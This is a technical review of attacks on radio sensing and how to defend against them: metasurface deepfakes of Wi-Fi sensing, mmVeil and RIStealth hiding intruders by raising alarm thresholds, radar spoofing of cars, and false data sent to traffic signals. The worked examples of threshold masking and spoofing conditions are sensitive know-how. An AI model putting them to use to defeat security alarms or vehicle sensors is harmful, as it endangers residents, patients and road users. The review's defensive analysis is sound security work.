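A planned Wi-Fi privacy amendment, 802.11bi, would protect the feedback. *11bi D1.0 editorial comments* (Huang, 2025) lists encryption of beamforming and channel reports among the amendment's features. An earlier proposal, *Proposed spec texts for protected version of unicast management frames* (Huang, Alexander and colleagues, 2022), makes protection optional and limits it to an access point and a connected client. In February 2026, an IEEE committee had a motion on its agenda to send the amendment to a formal ballot. Even after approval, older devices could still send readable feedback.

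| How the attacker learns the panel's effect | Result | Would encrypted feedback prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the device at the other end of the link | Errors of −37.3 to −36.3 dB in the laboratory | No |
| Reads beamforming feedback | Three breathing estimates close to the true rate | Yes |
| Builds a replica of the setup | Intended activity in 34% of cases | No |
| Places an antenna in the room | Intended activity in 58% of cases | No |
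| Copies an object's reflection | Each copy closest to its own object | No |

An attacker with an antenna in the room can still estimate the channel from the public training signal at the start of each Wi-Fi packet, even if the rest of the packet is encrypted. Encryption also cannot authenticate the measurement itself. But it would take away the easiest way to train the network and stop outsiders from using the feedback to monitor a home.

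Xiao and colleagues propose scrambling the feedback without changing the client devices. The router applies a transformation Q to its test signal and changes Q at random over time. If Q is unitary, and so preserves energy, the laptop measures HQ and reports Q†V. The router knows Q and can recover V, while an outsider sees values that change even when the room stays the same. This would also make it harder to learn the panel's effect from the feedback.

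*Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes adding controlled randomness when a device rounds its feedback values. This limits what eavesdroppers can learn about residents from the messages and keeps the standard format. But a sensing system that relied on the feedback would receive noisier data, and Kortz and colleagues found noisier measurements easier to imitate, so the method could make the residents' own sensor easier to deceive.

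### Can later processing find the forgery?

Kortz and colleagues' argument that no later processing can detect a physical deepfake applies only to the strongest of their three levels of success, a match to within the receiver's noise. Their Wi-Fi attack fell well short of that. The classifier correctly labelled 90.7% of the genuine recordings made at the mirrored antenna but only 58% of the copies. If the copies had matched the recordings to within the noise, the two figures should have been about the same.

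Across the 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel, the average error was −14.7 dB with the replica and −14.5 dB with the mirrored antenna, both more than 3% of the energy. Some individual frequencies matched much better, so a system that checked only those could miss the forgery. Comparing the whole band would give the system more evidence of it.

The search chooses a pattern for each moment independently, so the error varies from packet to packet and appears as noise across the Doppler spectrum. Kortz and colleagues think this noise hid slow movements such as sitting down and pushed the classifier towards walking. A defender could try to recognise the deception by looking for rapid fluctuations that begin and end with the supposed movement. The classifier did not check for these, and the researchers did not test a detector that did. They suggest planning whole sequences of patterns to smooth the changes,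 which would weaken such a check.

An imperfect match can still cause trouble, however, because people never clap in exactly the same way twice and a useful sensor has to accept a range of measurements. A strict test might reject the copies along with many genuine movements. Nobody has measured this trade-off, so the claim that processing cannot help is too strong for the attacks on Wi-Fi devices.

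A defender can also make matching harder by using more antennas, checking whether their measurements agree, and hopping to frequencies outside the panel's range. The test panel works in the 5 GHz band, so a second link at 2.4 GHz should show an empty room while the 5 GHz link shows someone walking. To fool both links, the attacker would need another panel, or one that covered both bands, and would have to keep the two false signals consistent.

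### Access to a still room

The attacker has to place a panel in the victim's surroundings, usually close to one of the Wi-Fi devices. In the laboratory, the panel stood 20 cm from the transmitting antennas. The power of its reflection is inversely proportional to the square of the product of its distances from the two devices. If the devices are 4 m apart, moving the panel from 20 cm to the side of one to the midpoint between them makes the reflection about 25 times weaker. A larger panel could compensate but would be harder to hide.

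The room also has to stay still, because any real movement adds its own reflection. Moving a chair or a laptop changes the paths the network learned, so its patterns no longer have the expected effect. An attacker who can read the feedback could notice this and retrain the network, but one who trained it in a replica would not. Chen and colleagues also conclude in their survey of metasurfaces that this spoofing works best in structured, stable scenes. They see the experiments as evidence of a weakness, rather than proof that the attack would work anywhere.

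Installing the panel may also leave evidence, because the panel adds a reflection even when it is not changing patterns. A sensor that had stored the room's usual channel could detect the difference, but new furniture would have a similar effect. An alarm for every such change would be useful in a locked server room but would cause too many false alarms in a bedroom.

### Care monitoring and building automation

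Fall detection is one of the main proposed uses of Wi-Fi sensing, because Wi-Fi sensing needs neither a camera nor a device on the person's body. Jiang and colleagues designed their attack around a care home where staff rely on fall detection. In their tests, the panel, placed 1 m from the transmitter, made a fall look like walking in more than 95% of attempts. The signal still contained the person's real movement, but the panel's stronger reflection masked it. This attack threatens someone who falls more directly than the other attack does, because it works even when someone in the room is moving.

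A panel that imitated normal breathing could delay help for a patient who had stopped breathing. The patient would be lying still, which would help the attack. But the real and false breathing would overlap until the patient's breathing stopped, and Kortz and colleagues did not test a change from both signals to the false one alone. They warn more generally that false vital signs could lead to the wrong treatment. A care provider could guard against both attacks with a second sensor that does not use radio reflections, such as a pressure mat in the bed or on the floor.

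In building automation, falsely detecting a person would usually do less harm. Lights, heating or ventilation might stay on in an empty office, and staff could correct the error once they noticed it. The error would be more serious if firefighters used the system to decide which rooms to search. None of these experiments involved a building-control system, so the effects would depend on how such a system responded to a false detection. Many buildings already measure carbon dioxide, which could help reveal the error because a reflecting panel would not raise the level in a closed room as people do.

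### The same kind of surface as a privacy screen

A resident can also use a metasurface to hide real movement from an eavesdropper. In *IRShield*, Staat, Mulzer and colleagues (2021) placed a metasurface beside a Wi-Fi device and kept changing its pattern at random. They tested it in an office against an eavesdropper outside the room who detected movement from fluctuations in the channel.

The eavesdropper first measures the fluctuations while nobody is moving and sets a threshold:

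u = median + 11 × MAD,

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the fluctuations vary. The panel makes the quiet channel fluctuate strongly and irregularly, which raises both terms. Real movement then often stays below the threshold.

Without the panel, the eavesdropper detected a rotating metal sheet in 35% to 100% of measurements, depending on where the devices stood. With the panel, the rate was 5% or less. An eavesdropper who lowered the threshold to the highest value from the quiet period did better, reaching 28% and 39% when the Wi-Fi device was at the more exposed of its two positions. Movement across the direct path was the hardest to hide, because it changed the channel more than the panel could. The panel had little effect on how many Wi-Fi packets failed.

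An eavesdropper can counter the resident's panel with another panel. In *The Battle of Metasurfaces*, a panel beside the eavesdropper's receiver partly cancelled the random changes made by the resident's panel and raised motion detection from 45% to 86% in one arrangement. When the resident's panel faced away from the eavesdropper, the eavesdropper's panel removed all of the resident's protection. Residents cannot know where an eavesdropper is, so they may need panels facing several directions.

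The random changes also disturb the resident's own motion sensor. Staat and colleagues suggest telling legitimate receivers which patterns the panel is using, so they can subtract its effect. If that worked, the panel might also make the sensor harder to deceive. *The Battle of Metasurfaces* treats one surface's random changes as noise for anyone trying to learn the effect of another, so an attacker might need more than 30,000 measurements to train the network. However, nobody has tested a privacy panel against a physical deepfake.

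## A radar alarm that misses an intruder

An intruder can hide from a security radar the same way a privacy panel hides movement, by raising the threshold that the movement has to exceed. The intruder's echo still shows up on the range-Doppler map, but the detector does not report it. Akinwale, Gao and colleagues demonstrated this in *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection*, presented at an IEEE security conference in 2025. Their attack, mmVeil, uses moving metal reflectors and no transmitter, and they put the cost of the hardware below $100. Randomly varied sweeps offer little protection, because metal reflects whatever the radar sends.

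### How two extra echoes hide a third

A radar that watches a fence also receives echoes from grass, walls and rain. With a low fixed threshold it would raise an alarm in every shower, and with a high one it would miss people on dry days. The adaptive threshold of a CFAR detector avoids this. In the cell-averaging version, which MadRadar also exploited,

threshold = N(P^(−1/N) − 1) × average of the neighbours,

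where N is the number of neighbouring cells and P is the probability that an empty cell triggers a detection by chance.

With 16 neighbours and P = 10⁻⁴, the multiplier is 16 × (10^0.25 − 1), or about 12.45. If the noise level is 1 everywhere, the threshold is 12.45 and the detector reports an echo of 20. If two of the neighbours rise to 10, the average becomes (14 × 1 + 2 × 10)/16 = 2.125 and the threshold rises to about 26.5, so the detector misses the same echo. The two raised cells don't cause an alarm either, because 10 is below the original threshold of 12.45.

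Stronger reflections can hide one another. Suppose three neighbouring cells each hold an echo of strength A. The other two echoes alone raise each cell's threshold to 12.45 × 2A/16, or 1.56A. This is more than A, so the detector reports none of the three, however large A is.

Radar engineers knew this could happen by accident long before anyone proposed it as an attack. *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations* (Rohling, 1983) describes how two targets close together in air or sea traffic can mask each other, so that one or both go undetected despite strong echoes.

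### What mmVeil hid

US rules allow security radars to transmit a thousand times more power between 61 and 61.5 GHz than across the wider band around it. According to Akinwale and colleagues, operators therefore tend to use the narrow band, which gives longer range but limits the distance resolution to 30 cm. At that resolution, a person fills only a few cells.

The researchers built their own alarm from a commercial radar board and standard processing software. In the first test, a person walked towards it holding a metal plate to one side, where it did not block the person's echo, and the detector missed the person. When the researchers replaced the plate's cells in the recorded map with values from nearby empty cells, the detector found the person. This is good evidence that the plate worked by raising the detector's threshold.

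In the full attack, the intruder carries a rotating set of reflectors. The rotation gives them slightly different distances and speeds, which spreads their echoes over the cells around the intruder's. The researchers scored each attempt frame by frame, at 40 frames a second. A frame counted as a success only if the detector reported no moving object, neither the intruder nor a reflector.

| Intruder | Place | Distance from the radar | Frames with nothing reported |
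|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Empty car park | 15 to 10 m | 44% |
| Robot | Corridor 1.5 m wide | 15 to 10 m | 34% |
| Person | Empty car park | 15 to 13 m | 15% |
| Person wearing radar-absorbing foam | Empty car park | 15 to 13 m | 39% |

Each figure is an average over ten runs. Without the reflectors, the detector found the robot in every frame. A person is harder to hide because the body returns a stronger echo and its parts move at different speeds. In the corridor, reflections from the walls probably disturbed the pattern.

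The attack's success depended heavily on the radar's settings, while small changes in the robot's speed had almost no effect. Akinwale and colleagues tried 15 combinations of distance and speed resolution. The attack hid the intruder in more than 30% of frames in only four of them, reaching at most 46%, and it did not work at all in two. Even in those four, the rate fell below 30% once the intruder came within about 3 to 6 m of the radar. The researchers found no rule for predicting which settings are safe, so they advise operators to test a configuration before relying on it. They assumed that the attacker knows the radar's position, resolution and threshold settings.

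### Would the alarm have sounded?

Even with 44% of frames hidden, an alarm that responded to any single detection would have sounded almost immediately. At 0.3 m/s, the robot took about 17 seconds to cover its 5 m, or roughly 670 frames, and the detector reported something in more than 370 of them.

However, a practical alarm cannot be that sensitive. The radar's map distinguished 128 speeds, so if it also covered 100 distances, it had 12,800 cells. The researchers set the chance of a false detection at 1 in 100,000 per cell. That would produce about five false detections a second, so the software has to wait for a detection to repeat before sounding the alarm.

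Whether the robot sets off the alarm then depends on how many detections the alarm requires and over what period. Suppose it needs detections in three consecutive frames at roughly the same place, and the frames in which the robot is hidden are scattered at random. The robot would set it off after about 11 frames on average, or a little over a quarter of a second. If the hidden frames came in long runs, the robot could get much farther, but the published averages do not show whether they did. An alarm that required detections in 80% of frames over several seconds would probably miss the robot altogether. mmVeil defeats the detector in many frames, but the researchers did not test it against alarm software that applies such rules.

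### A Wi-Fi alarm whose threshold rises over time

An earlier attack on Wi-Fi intrusion detection provides stronger evidence of a complete failure. In *RIStealth*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) used a programmable metasurface about 31 cm square to hide a walking person.

A Wi-Fi alarm of this kind, like the eavesdropper hindered by the privacy panel, reports movement when the channel's fluctuation exceeds a threshold. Because the background differs between rooms and changes during the day, the alarm keeps resetting the threshold based on the last period in which it detected no movement. RIStealth exploits this reliance on earlier measurements, much as mmVeil exploits reliance on neighbouring cells.

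Suppose the threshold is twice the latest quiet fluctuation level, so a level of 1 sets it at 2. The panel raises the level to 1.8, which causes no alarm, and the threshold rises to 3.6. The panel then raises the level to 3.2, again without an alarm, and the threshold rises to 6.4. A person whose movement alone would measure 5 now brings the total to √(3.2² + 5²), or about 5.9, because independent fluctuations add by their squares. That is below the threshold, so the alarm doesn't sound, although at the start it would have detected a movement less than half as strong.

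Zhou and colleagues reproduced a published alarm algorithm and installed it in a classroom. It detected 95.1% of ordinary intrusions, with a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%, but only 16.4% of intrusions in which the intruder used the panel. Four volunteers made about 30 attempts each. They carried the panel in with its reflection turned away from the receiver, put it down and waited about 20 seconds while it raised the alarm's threshold. The detection rates count whole intrusions, so they are more informative than mmVeil's frame counts.

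The attack was weaker when the panel stood behind a wall, and the most pronounced movements still triggered the alarm. The experiment also used only one transmitter and one receiver. Zhou and colleagues say that commercial products widely use adaptive thresholds, but they did not test one.

Basing the alarm's threshold on typical fluctuations over the previous day would help, because an attacker would then need hours to raise it. However, the alarm would also take hours to adjust to a new fan or air conditioner.

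### Ranking the neighbours instead of averaging them

Rohling's remedy for accidental masking was the ordered-statistic CFAR detector, which multiplies one of the ranked neighbours, such as the 12th weakest of 16, instead of their average. For the kth value, the multiplier m has to satisfy

P = ∏ (N − i)/(N − i + m), with i running from 0 to k − 1.

For N = 16, k = 12 and P = 10⁻⁴, m is about 11.1. In the worked example, two neighbours have risen to 10 and the other 14 are still at 1. The 12th value is therefore 1, the threshold stays at 11.1, and the detector reports the echo of 20.

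In real noise, some neighbours are stronger than others by chance, so removing two weak ones from the ranking raises the 12th value. The table below uses the standard model of radar noise, in which the power in each cell follows an exponential distribution, with the intruder's cell fixed at 20.

| | Averaged neighbours | 12th-ranked neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in perfectly even noise | 12.45 | 11.1 |
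| The same, with two neighbours at 10 | 26.5 | 11.1 |
| Chance of detection in random noise | 98% | 89% |
| The same, with two neighbours at 10 | 0.2% | 59% |

Ranking preserves most of the detections that the attack would have removed, but the detector misses more intruders when there is no attack. A single value is a less reliable estimate of the noise than an average of 16, so the detector needs a higher threshold on average to keep the same false-alarm rate. For 16 neighbours and P = 10⁻⁶, Rohling calculated a loss of 0.93 dB, so an echo has to be about 24% stronger to be detected, which shortens the radar's range by about 5%. With 32 neighbours and the 24th value, the loss falls to 0.48 dB.

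Akinwale and colleagues tested several kinds of threshold and found that the median nearly eliminated mmVeil's effect, though they give no figure. Their detector compared each cell with 56 neighbours, so an attacker would have to raise about half of them to shift the median much. By Rohling's figures, the median's loss is 2.3 dB with 16 neighbours but only 1.1 dB with 32, so it works best with a large window. It can also produce more false alarms at the edge of a strongly reflecting area, such as a hedge, because it leaves less of a safety margin there.

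A ranked threshold also fails abruptly. If the attacker in the even-noise example raises five neighbours instead of two, the 12th value becomes 10 and the threshold jumps to 111, whereas the averaged threshold would rise only to about 48. Akinwale and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated set of reflectors might succeed by reaching more cells.

Designers can keep the average and enlarge the window instead. *Fourth-Order Co-Channel Interference-Aware OFDM-ISAC Sensing in Cluttered Environments* (2026), a simulation study, averages 360 neighbours and multiplies the result by 9.33 to set the threshold. Two cells at 10 would raise that threshold by only 5%, and it would take about 46 such cells to hide an echo of 20. But a large window adapts poorly where the background changes sharply, as it does along a wall. The study includes the ranked threshold only as a benchmark, so averaging remains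 a normal choice more than 40 years after Rohling's paper.

### Treating a noisy background as a warning

Both attacks work by making the background stronger. An alarm could therefore compare the current background with the level it has stored for the same place and warn the operator when the difference is large.

Like a detection, the warning should count only if it repeats across frames. In the worked example, the attack doubles the average of the neighbouring cells, which ordinary noise would also do in about one window in 5,000. A radar that checks thousands of cells in every frame would therefore give false warnings constantly if one doubling were enough to trigger them. Chance fluctuations last for one frame, while mmVeil's reflectors have to keep raising the background for as long as the intruder is in view.

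Rain, moving branches and animals also raise the background for long periods. Zhou and colleagues point out that this creates a dilemma, because designers introduced adaptive thresholds to stop such changes from causing alarms. An attacker could also raise and lower the background irregularly to make it look natural. A reasonable compromise is to let the threshold adapt up to a fixed ceiling. Above that ceiling, the system would warn that it can no longer detect reliably, as a drone sensor should when there is too much noise.

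Akinwale and colleagues also suggest replacing the threshold with a neural network, because the intruder is easy to see on the map even among the reflectors. They did not build one. It would need more computing power and a large set of training recordings, and it would have its own weaknesses, as the faceted objects on parked cars showed.

### A second sensor at the fence

Companies sell ground radar for sites with long perimeters and few guards. The trade publication SecurityInfoWatch recommends it for remote substations, power plants, prisons and airports. HSToday's *Dynetics Debuts Surveillance Radar for Critical Infrastructure* adds water systems to the list. The articles don't specify which kind of threshold the products use or whether mmVeil would work against them. Neither Akinwale's group nor Zhou's reports a break-in that used these methods.

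An intrusion alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) gives this as the reason nuclear power plants must detect anyone who enters, or tries to enter, the protected area or the strip beside its barrier. Suppose an intruder needs six minutes to get from the fence to a critical building, and guards arrive four minutes after an alarm. If the radar detects the intruder at the fence, the guards reach the building two minutes before the intruder. If the radar misses the intruder and a door sensor raises the alarm with three minutes left, the guards arrive a minute late. At a remote substation, the guards may be much farther away. At a prison, the intruder may only want to leave contraband near the fence, and if the radar misses the intruder, nobody might look for it.

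A different kind of sensor is the most dependable of these defences, because metal reflectors don't affect a fence that detects someone climbing it. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a technical guide for sites licensed by the US nuclear regulator, covers taut wires, buried cables and infrared beams as well as microwave sensors. Each sensor has to be able to raise the alarm on its own, as with the sensors on a car.

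Many sites use video to check what caused an alarm, which doesn't help if the radar never raises one. A camera that detects movement by itself would help, at least in good visibility.

A second radar placed elsewhere is a weaker safeguard but might still expose mmVeil. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026), a survey, recommends illuminating a scene from several angles to find hidden targets. Each radar would measure different distances and speeds for the reflectors, so an arrangement that hides the intruder from one may not work on the other. The second radar should not look across the intruder's likely path at right angles, because someone crossing its view produces almost no Doppler shift and may look like part of the background.

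## From a false reading to a crash or a traffic jam

Guards may have minutes to check a doubtful intruder alarm, but a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) has a second or two. In that time, its software has to decide whether to brake for an obstacle that may not exist.

### From the echo to the brakes

Tracking software links a new detection to earlier ones of the same object, and fusion software compares the result with camera and lidar data. Decision logic then estimates the danger, often from the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. Finally, the car warns the driver, brakes partly or brakes fully.

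NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter from the US road safety regulator to the truck maker Daimler, covers most of this chain. NHTSA asks how Daimler's system identifies false target tracks, what starts and ends each level of braking, and how hard and how long the system can brake. It also asks about interference from other vehicles' radars and what a driver must do to override the system. The letter concerns unintended errors, but the answers would matter just as much in an attack, because the brakes respond to a false track the same way whatever caused it.

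A tracker can reject a target whose distance and speed disagree, and fusion can require a second sensor to confirm it. If neither check establishes whether the target is real, the decision logic can still limit the damage by braking gently until confirmation arrives, but no single response is safe in both cases. Suppose a car at 30 m/s brakes at 2 m/s² for one second before braking at 8 m/s². If the target is false and the car releases the brakes after that second, it has slowed by only 2 m/s. If the target is real, the car needs 78 m to stop, compared with 56 m if it had braked hard immediately, so it hits a stationary vehicle 56 m away at about 19 m/s.

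An attentive driver can also override the error, as Tesla owners who complained of phantom braking typically did by pressing the accelerator. But a driver's foot may already be on the accelerator, and NHTSA asks Daimler whether the driver must release the pedal fully before pressing it again.

A driver-assistance system can hand control back to the driver when its sensors become unreliable, provided it detects the problem in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which concerns Tesla's driver-assistance software in about 2.4 million cars, describes the problem as a failure to detect that poor visibility had degraded the system and to warn the driver appropriately. A radar needs the same kind of self-check to detect when an attacker has raised its background noise, though NHTSA's investigation is not about radar.

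### Extra cars, missing cars and wrong speeds

A false target can make a car brake or swerve for no reason, which mainly endangers the people behind or beside it. A missed target endangers the people in the car and whoever is in front. If a car at 30 m/s first detects a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead and brakes at 8 m/s², it hits that vehicle at 16 m/s, compared with 30 m/s if it never detects the vehicle.

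A wrong speed can cause either kind of crash. Suppose a car is 40 m ahead and travelling at the same speed as the car behind it. If the radar reports a closing speed of 20 m/s, the time to collision appears to be 2 seconds, which could trigger unnecessary emergency braking. Now suppose the car ahead is stopped 40 m away. The true time to collision is 1.3 seconds, but a reported closing speed of 5 m/s makes it appear to be 8 seconds, and the software may not brake yet.

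In both examples, a camera would confirm that there is a car ahead, so a fusion rule that checks only whether an object exists would accept the false speed. Checking the speed against the change in distance over time would work better. In half a second, the gap to the stopped car shrinks by 15 m, while at the reported speed it would shrink by only 2.5 m. To pass this check, an attacker would have to falsify the distance too.

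### How long the braking lasts

Two cars travel at 30 m/s, 30 m apart. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard. While both cars are braking, the gap in metres after t seconds is

30 − 4t² + 4(t − 1.5)² = 39 − 12t.

The gap between the cars reaches zero after 3.25 seconds. By then the front car has slowed to 4 m/s and the follower to 16 m/s, so they collide at a closing speed of 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

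If the false braking lasts only one second, the front car slows to 22 m/s and, in this example, stays at that speed. The gap has shrunk to 22 m when the driver behind reacts. That driver takes another second to match the front car's speed, and the gap shrinks by another 4 m, to 18 m.

A simpler way to calculate how much the gap shrinks is to multiply the reaction time by the speed lost, because the follower repeats the front car's braking 1.5 seconds late. Here that gives 1.5 × 8 = 12 m. The front car would have to lose 20 m/s, which takes 2.5 seconds of hard braking, to use up all 30 m. A driver who had left more than 45 m would avoid the crash even if the front car stopped completely. But if the follower is a lorry 30 m behind that can brake at only 5 m/s², and the front car brakes to a full stop, they crash after 3 seconds at a closing speed of about 16 m/s.

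An attacker who wants a rear-end crash therefore has to keep a false target convincing for seconds, unless the following car is very close or slow to react. This gives tracking software time to find inconsistencies. Limiting how long a car brakes without confirmation would also prevent many of these crashes, but it has the drawback calculated earlier when the obstacle is real.

### Phantom braking without an attacker

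Phantom braking happens without any attack, and NHTSA has several investigations into it. The crashes and injuries in the table are alleged in reports to NHTSA or the manufacturer.

| Vehicles | Sensors | Reports | Crashes | Injury incidents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler trucks, 2017–2022 | Apparently radar; others unspecified | 347 | 24 | 13 | Open in April 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Camera and radar | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47 | 93 | Apparently open |
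| Honda Insight and Passport | Unspecified | 475 | 3 | 2 | Upgraded in January 2025 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–2022 | Radar and camera, later camera only | About 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 |

The truck investigation has the most serious allegations. According to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), it covers about 250,000 vehicles, and one report involves a fatality, although the document's table lists zero deaths. Daimler told the regulator that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and reduced speed by 5 mph. By the shortcut above, a following driver loses only 3.4 m in such a case. The alleged crashes may therefore involve rarer, longer braking, or followers who were already too close. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the duration and force of the braking in each incident, which would help settle this.

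Three generations of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system had similar failure rates, while a different braking system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower claim rate on the same truck models and years. This suggests that the design of the braking system is a more likely cause than the roads or the drivers. Trucking Dive reports that some drivers had the problem near bridges and overhead signs, which a radar that measures height poorly can mistake for a stationary vehicle in the lane. Radar is therefore a plausible cause, but NHTSA has not identified the cause.

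NHTSA's investigation of Honda began with 278 complaints and six crashes, according to the agency's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). The counts grew to those in the table when NHTSA upgraded the investigation in 2024 and added newer models. The alleged injury incidents outnumber the crashes, so some people may have been hurt by the braking itself. CarComplaints' *Forward Collision Avoidance* lists the camera, the radar and the software among the components under investigation. A separate investigation covers about 295,000 Insight and Passport vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). In both investigations, Honda said some customers may not have understood the system's limitations, while many owners said dealers could not reproduce the fault or called it normal.

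A US jury also found for Honda in a class action over phantom braking in the CR-V and Accord, the Miami Herald (2026) reported in April. Honda had acknowledged in court that the system was not flawless but argued that it was not legally defective, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*. The verdict concerned liability, so it provides little evidence of how often the cars brake for no reason.

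Tesla's case has by far the most reports and no identified collisions. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars and concerns adaptive cruise control and related driver assistance, which are separate from Tesla's automatic emergency braking. In the typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within 1 to 3 seconds at highway speed. A following driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would lose about 7 to 13 m of gap, which is consistent with NHTSA's conclusion that the braking did not shorten gaps enough to cause a collision. NHTSA received only three reports in 2026 before it closed the case, and it says that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

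Some of the Tesla data coincided with the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and many complaints described sunny roads with shadows, so these reports are poor evidence about radar. They show that removing the radar does not eliminate phantom braking, and they give a rough idea of the harm to expect from brief false braking while drivers are paying attention.

None of these numbers gives a reliable rate, because many owners never complain and others complain after hearing about a case in the news. NHTSA noticed that Tesla complaints rose around recalls and media coverage. The number of cars that can brake by themselves will keep growing, although NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a later deadline for requiring the feature.

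### From a forged echo to a driving decision

Among the experiments on active radar spoofing, the car-park test by Sun and colleagues came closest to vehicle control, because a driver carried out the Apollo software's decisions. Its five scenarios show how much the outcome depends on the planning software.

In the simplest case, the car was waiting at a red light when a false obstacle appeared 13 m ahead. Apollo kept the car stopped after the light turned green. If the obstacle had been more than 15 m away with a free lane beside it, Apollo would have driven around it, so an attacker might need to block both lanes.

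In the hard-braking scenario, the researchers placed a false obstacle 27 m in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h and moved it closer. Apollo decided on emergency braking. Sun and colleagues cite a driver reaction time of 2.3 seconds. A driver behind who took that long to react would need a gap of about 32 m to avoid a crash if the car stopped completely and both braked equally hard. In a third scenario, a false obstacle approaching from 40 m made Apollo slow down and then change lane.

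The last two scenarios combined a false target with a real one that appeared in the wrong place. In the first, a false obstacle made the car move into the next lane, where the attackers had made a real vehicle ahead appear 6 degrees to the side, as if it were in another lane. In the second, the car slowed behind a false vehicle. When that vehicle vanished, the car accelerated towards a stationary obstacle whose position on the radar the attackers had shifted about 4 m sideways. Sun and colleagues conclude that the car would have crashed. A system designed only to prevent phantom braking would not address this danger, which arose when the false target disappeared.

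In the experiment, forged echoes led to bad decisions, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The test car carried lidar and several cameras, yet Apollo made these decisions from the radar's detections. The car also drove much more slowly than the scenarios assumed. The 2024 attack on camera, lidar and radar together suggests that using the other sensors would not always help. The evidence still lacks a closed-track trial in which a production car uses all its own sensors and applies its own brakes.

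### One false vehicle at a traffic light

Deceiving a traffic signal affects everyone who uses the junction. The best evidence of the possible scale comes from false messages rather than false reflections. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied I-SIG, a signal system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that plans the lights using the position and speed sent by vehicles with a radio unit. It had been deployed at junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California.

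According to *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (2020), I-SIG estimates each vehicle's arrival time by dividing its distance to the stop line by its speed. It then optimises signal timing at two levels. The upper level chooses how long each group of compatible green phases should last, to minimise total delay or queue length, and the lower level sets the timing within that period. Because the roadside computer has limited processing power, I-SIG plans only one signal cycle ahead. The planner uses explicit rules, so an attacker does not need to exploit a trained model.

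A single false speed report can distort such a plan. A car 100 m from the stop line at 10 m/s should arrive in 10 seconds, but if it reports 2 m/s, the controller calculates an arrival time of 50 seconds. It may then reserve green time for a car that has already passed.

While many vehicles still lack radio units, the controller has to estimate where they are, so one false report can make it infer a whole queue. Suppose a car reports that it is standing 150 m from the stop line. At 7.5 m per queued car, the controller could infer a queue of 20 cars, which would need about 40 seconds of green to clear, even if the lane is empty. Chen and colleagues call for more robust algorithms during the transition to 95% connected vehicles, which they say could take 30 years.

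In simulated traffic, I-SIG reduced total delay by about 27% when there was no attack. False data from one vehicle increased that delay by 68%, making it 23% longer than without I-SIG, according to Trend Micro's *Study*. If the delay without I-SIG is 100, it is about 73 with I-SIG and about 123 when I-SIG is attacked.

Some journeys were much worse than those totals suggest. Boing Boing's *US smart traffic flow systems vulnerability would allow a single car* (2018) reports that a fifth of cars took seven minutes to cross a junction that normally took half a minute. The Register (2018) gives 14 minutes, probably by mistaking the ratio for the time, since seven minutes is 14 times half a minute.

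The attacker in this study controls the radio unit in their own vehicle or someone else's and sends false data through it. Authenticating the sender would not necessarily help, because the messages come from a genuine unit. Echoes pose a similar problem, because an authentic signal can produce a false distance reading.

Other simulations also use false messages. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) injected invented vehicles into a network of adaptive signals and counted only the waiting times of real ones. The impact was substantial even though the attacker did not work out the best strategy and simply targeted the signal phase that would cause the largest delay. *Evaluating Cybersecurity Risks of Cooperative Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic Environments* (2021) considers an attacker near a motorway ramp who alters messages so that a moving car seems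 to have stopped. The reported position stays fixed and the reported speed is zero, so checking that the two agree would not expose the attack.

### Radar at signals, ramps and crossings

Traffic engineers use roadside radar to detect vehicles at signals, and some British level crossings use radar with lidar to check that the tracks are clear. Apparently nobody has published a test of how a false echo affects a traffic signal, a ramp signal or a level crossing.

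A controller that calculated arrival times from false radar readings would make the same mistake as I-SIG. The false speeds that an attacker's roadside surface produced in simulation would change those times. An attacker has less freedom with reflections than with messages, which can place a car anywhere in any lane. A false echo has to come from a plausible direction, and a radar might dismiss a stationary one as a sign or a kerb.

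The harm depends on what the controller is allowed to do. Traffic signals normally have a separate safeguard against giving green to conflicting directions, so false vehicles should cause queues rather than direct collisions. If a ramp signal's sensors falsely detected slow traffic on the motorway, the signal could hold cars back until the queue reached the streets behind. At a level crossing, a false obstacle would delay a train, which is a safe failure. Hiding a real car there would be far more dangerous, because the system could report that the crossing was clear.

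Traffic signals also have a better fallback than cars do. If an operator detects false data, the junction can return to a fixed timetable. In the I-SIG example, this would reduce the delay from 123 to roughly 100, so drivers would lose only the benefit of the adaptive system.

Detecting the false data is harder, and researchers tend to rely on roadside sensors to do it. Chen and colleagues recommend checking vehicle messages against these sensors. Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, combine them with traffic invariants, which are relationships that genuine traffic should obey. If the sensor is a radar, an attacker would have to forge both a message and a matching echo, which is more difficult than forging either alone. The check would still be weaker than one that used both a radar and a camera.

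### Why attack a radar at all?

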